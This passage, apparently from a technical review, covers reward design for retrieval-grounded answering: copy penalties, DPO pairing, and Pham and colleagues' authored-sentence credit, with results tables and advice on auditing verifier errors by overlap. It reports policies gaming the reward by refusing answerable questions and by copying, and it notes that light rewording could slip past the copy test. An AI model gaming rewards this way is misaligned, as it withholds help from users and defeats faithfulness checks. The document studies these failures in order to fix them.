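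The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the answer's copy share from its reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple to the support gap in the starting model's answers, 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that copied sentences would receive no more reward on average than written ones. Copying fell sharply, but the policy declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Refusing is an easy way to earn this reward, because a sentence saying that the passages don't contain the answer copies nothing and so avoids the penalty. The verifier must also have accepted most of these refusals, since the reward reached 92.0 even though nearly two thirds of the answers were refusals. Many of the refusals were unhelpful. Across the models and question collections, Gemma classified the passages as fully or partly answering 47.2% of the questions that the policies trained with the copy penalty refused.

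In their DPO experiment, Pham and colleagues chose pairs of answers whose copy shares differed by at most two percentage points, and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher faithfulness reward. Although the paired answers differed so little in copying, the model's copy share still rose by about six points, compared with about 15 for ordinary DPO. One possible reason is that the verifier gives higher scores to authored sentences that are close to the source, and a model that learns to stay close may end up copying more.

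None of these methods makes the verifier accept a paraphrase it would otherwise reject. The penalties make one way of avoiding rejections less rewarding, and the policy learns other ways.

### Rewarding only authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' own remedy, authored-sentence credit, gives no reward for copying or for empty sentences. A sentence has to pass three tests to earn credit:

- Its copy share is below one half, so it counts as authored.
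- The verifier doesn't accept it when it reads only the question, so the sentence isn't vacuous.
- The verifier accepts it when it reads the passages.

The credit also depends on p, the verifier's probability that the passages support the sentence. For a sentence that passes the first two tests,

credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.49 at 0.7, about 0.85 at 0.9, and 1 at certainty.

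The second change is that authored-sentence credit computes a separate advantage for each sentence, by comparing its credit with the credits of all the sentences in all the sampled answers to the question. GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. The calculation is otherwise the same.

Suppose the question is "How did the firm respond to falling profits?" and the passage is the invented sentence about the firm that sacked half its employees. The model samples two answers of two sentences each.

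| Answer | Sentence | Verifier's probability | Credit | GRPO advantage | Sentence advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The firm sacked half of its employees after profits fell. | 0.98 | 0 (copied) | +1 | −0.58 |
| A | The firm responded to falling profits. | 0.95 | 0 (vacuous) | +1 | −0.58 |
| B | Half the staff lost their jobs. | 0.90 | 0.85 | −1 | +1.73 |
| B | The company dismissed one in two of its staff following a third consecutive annual drop in profits. | 0.40 | 0 (rejected) | −1 | −0.58 |

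With the ordinary faithfulness reward, answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0.5, so GRPO encourages the copied and vacuous sentences in A and discourages both faithful sentences in B. Authored-sentence credit encourages B's first sentence, but it discourages the second, a faithful paraphrase that the verifier wrongly rejected, as much as it discourages the copied and vacuous sentences. If the verifier had also given that paraphrase 0.90, both sentences in B would have received an advantage of +1.

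### Results of authored-sentence credit

Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five question collections, three of which were kept out of training. Across these 20 settings, the error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38%, as judged by Gemma, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%, as judged by MiniCheck-Flan-T5. Neither Gemma nor MiniCheck-Flan-T5 had been used in training. The table gives averages over the five collections.

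| Model | Authored sentences with errors, before and after (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer, before and after | Copy share, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7, 2.9 | 2.2, 3.0 | 28.1, 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0, 5.4 | 2.2, 3.0 | 29.8, 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9, 10.9 | 1.1, 1.6 | 38.0, 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9, 16.1 | 0.9, 1.6 | 40.3, 24.5 |

The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 settings, and none of the increases in the other four was statistically significant. This count matters because a lower error rate could still mean more errors per answer if the model writes many more sentences.

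Human annotators confirmed part of the improvement. They judged 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences on ELI5 unsupported before training and 24.8% after. For the trained model, they read one sentence per question, without knowing which model had written each sentence. The relative reduction is smaller than the one measured with Gemma for the same model and collection (27.9% to 17.4%), but it doesn't depend on any verifier.

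Two language-model judges rated the trained models' answers as a whole about equal to the starting models' answers. The trained models also refused less often, even when refusing was right. When the starting model had correctly said that the passages lacked the answer, Gemma usually preferred that refusal to the trained model's attempt.

Pham and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen3.5-9B.

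- Without the copy test, the average copy share was 33.3%, higher than before training.
- Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on ExpertQA doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.
- With one advantage for the whole answer, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but the error rate rose on four of the five collections.
- With full credit for every accepted sentence, whatever its probability, the error rate rose on all five.

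The last result supports graded credit, but grading may disadvantage paraphrase. If the verifier accepts a near-copy with a probability of 0.95 and a distant paraphrase with 0.6, the near-copy receives 0.93 and the paraphrase only 0.26. The verifier's bias toward familiar wording can then affect the reward even when it accepts both. The average copy share was slightly higher with graded credit (22.2%) than with full credit (20.9%), but this difference is too small to mean much.

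### Why the verifier's error remains

The copy test only detects verbatim matches. "The firm dismissed half of its employees after earnings fell for three years straight" follows the invented source almost word for word, but its only match of five or more words is "half of its employees after". Its copy share is 5/14, or 36%, so it counts as authored. A policy could therefore avoid both the copy test and the verifier's false negatives by changing a few words in each source sentence.

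Pham and colleagues found little sign that their policies did this. After training, the policies wrote more sentences of their own, and in 17 of the 20 settings they wrote fewer near-copies than the starting models. However, the sentences they wrote were typically no further from the source. The median ROUGE-L precision between an authored sentence and the closest passage sentence was 0.42 both before and after training.

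We might expect this if the verifier still rejects distant paraphrases, though a policy could also keep its usual style for other reasons. Authored-sentence credit stops the policy from escaping false negatives by copying, but a faithful paraphrase that the verifier rejects still earns nothing, and the policy can still learn to write the kinds of paraphrase that the verifier accepts.

A better verifier could replace the current one without any other change to the method. The credit calculation could also include a second reading of rejected sentences, needed only for authored sentences that aren't vacuous. Pham and colleagues tried neither, so it is unknown how much more freely the policies would write with either change.

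### Reporting errors by overlap

Developers can't use balanced accuracy or the final reward to tell whether any of these remedies has worked. Godbole and Jia recommend that verifier developers report true positive and true negative rates separately, and that users check claims sampled from different levels of ROUGE overlap. Combining these recommendations would give both rates for each overlap bin. A remedy that works should raise the true positive rate in the lowest-overlap bins without lowering the true negative rate.

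Each bin also needs enough human-labelled claims. If a bin has only 20 supported claims, one changed verdict moves the true positive rate by five points. The labelled claims should also come from the policy that the developer is training, both before and after training. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models' news summaries, but by only 0.8 points for larger models' summaries. One system can therefore look better than another just because the verifier judges it more accurately.

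When labels are expensive, rejected low-overlap claims are a good place to start because false negatives are most likely there. If a reviewer checks 50 of them and finds that 35 are supported, the estimated share of wrong rejections is 70%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 56% to 81%, is narrow enough to show that the verifier has a serious problem.

To calculate the verifier's true positive rate, the reviewer needs a sample of accepted claims as well as rejected ones. Suppose the bin contains 200 claims, of which the verifier rejects 60 and accepts 140. If 70% of the rejected claims and 95% of the accepted ones are supported, the verifier has wrongly rejected 42 claims and correctly accepted 133, so its true positive rate is 133/175, or 76%.

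A verifier that explains its verdicts could make the review faster. SEVA, built by Yuan and colleagues, lists which parts of the claim match the source, which don't, and which it couldn't find. A reviewer can see at once, for example, that SEVA rejected a claim because it treated "emissions" and "greenhouse gas output" as different things. But SEVA is less accurate than some verifiers that give only a label. Its F1 score on the ClearFacts benchmark is 69.0, compared with 81.2 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Reviewers should judge the paraphrase before reading SEVA's explanation, since a plausible objection to one word could persuade them to reject a paraphrase they would otherwise have accepted.
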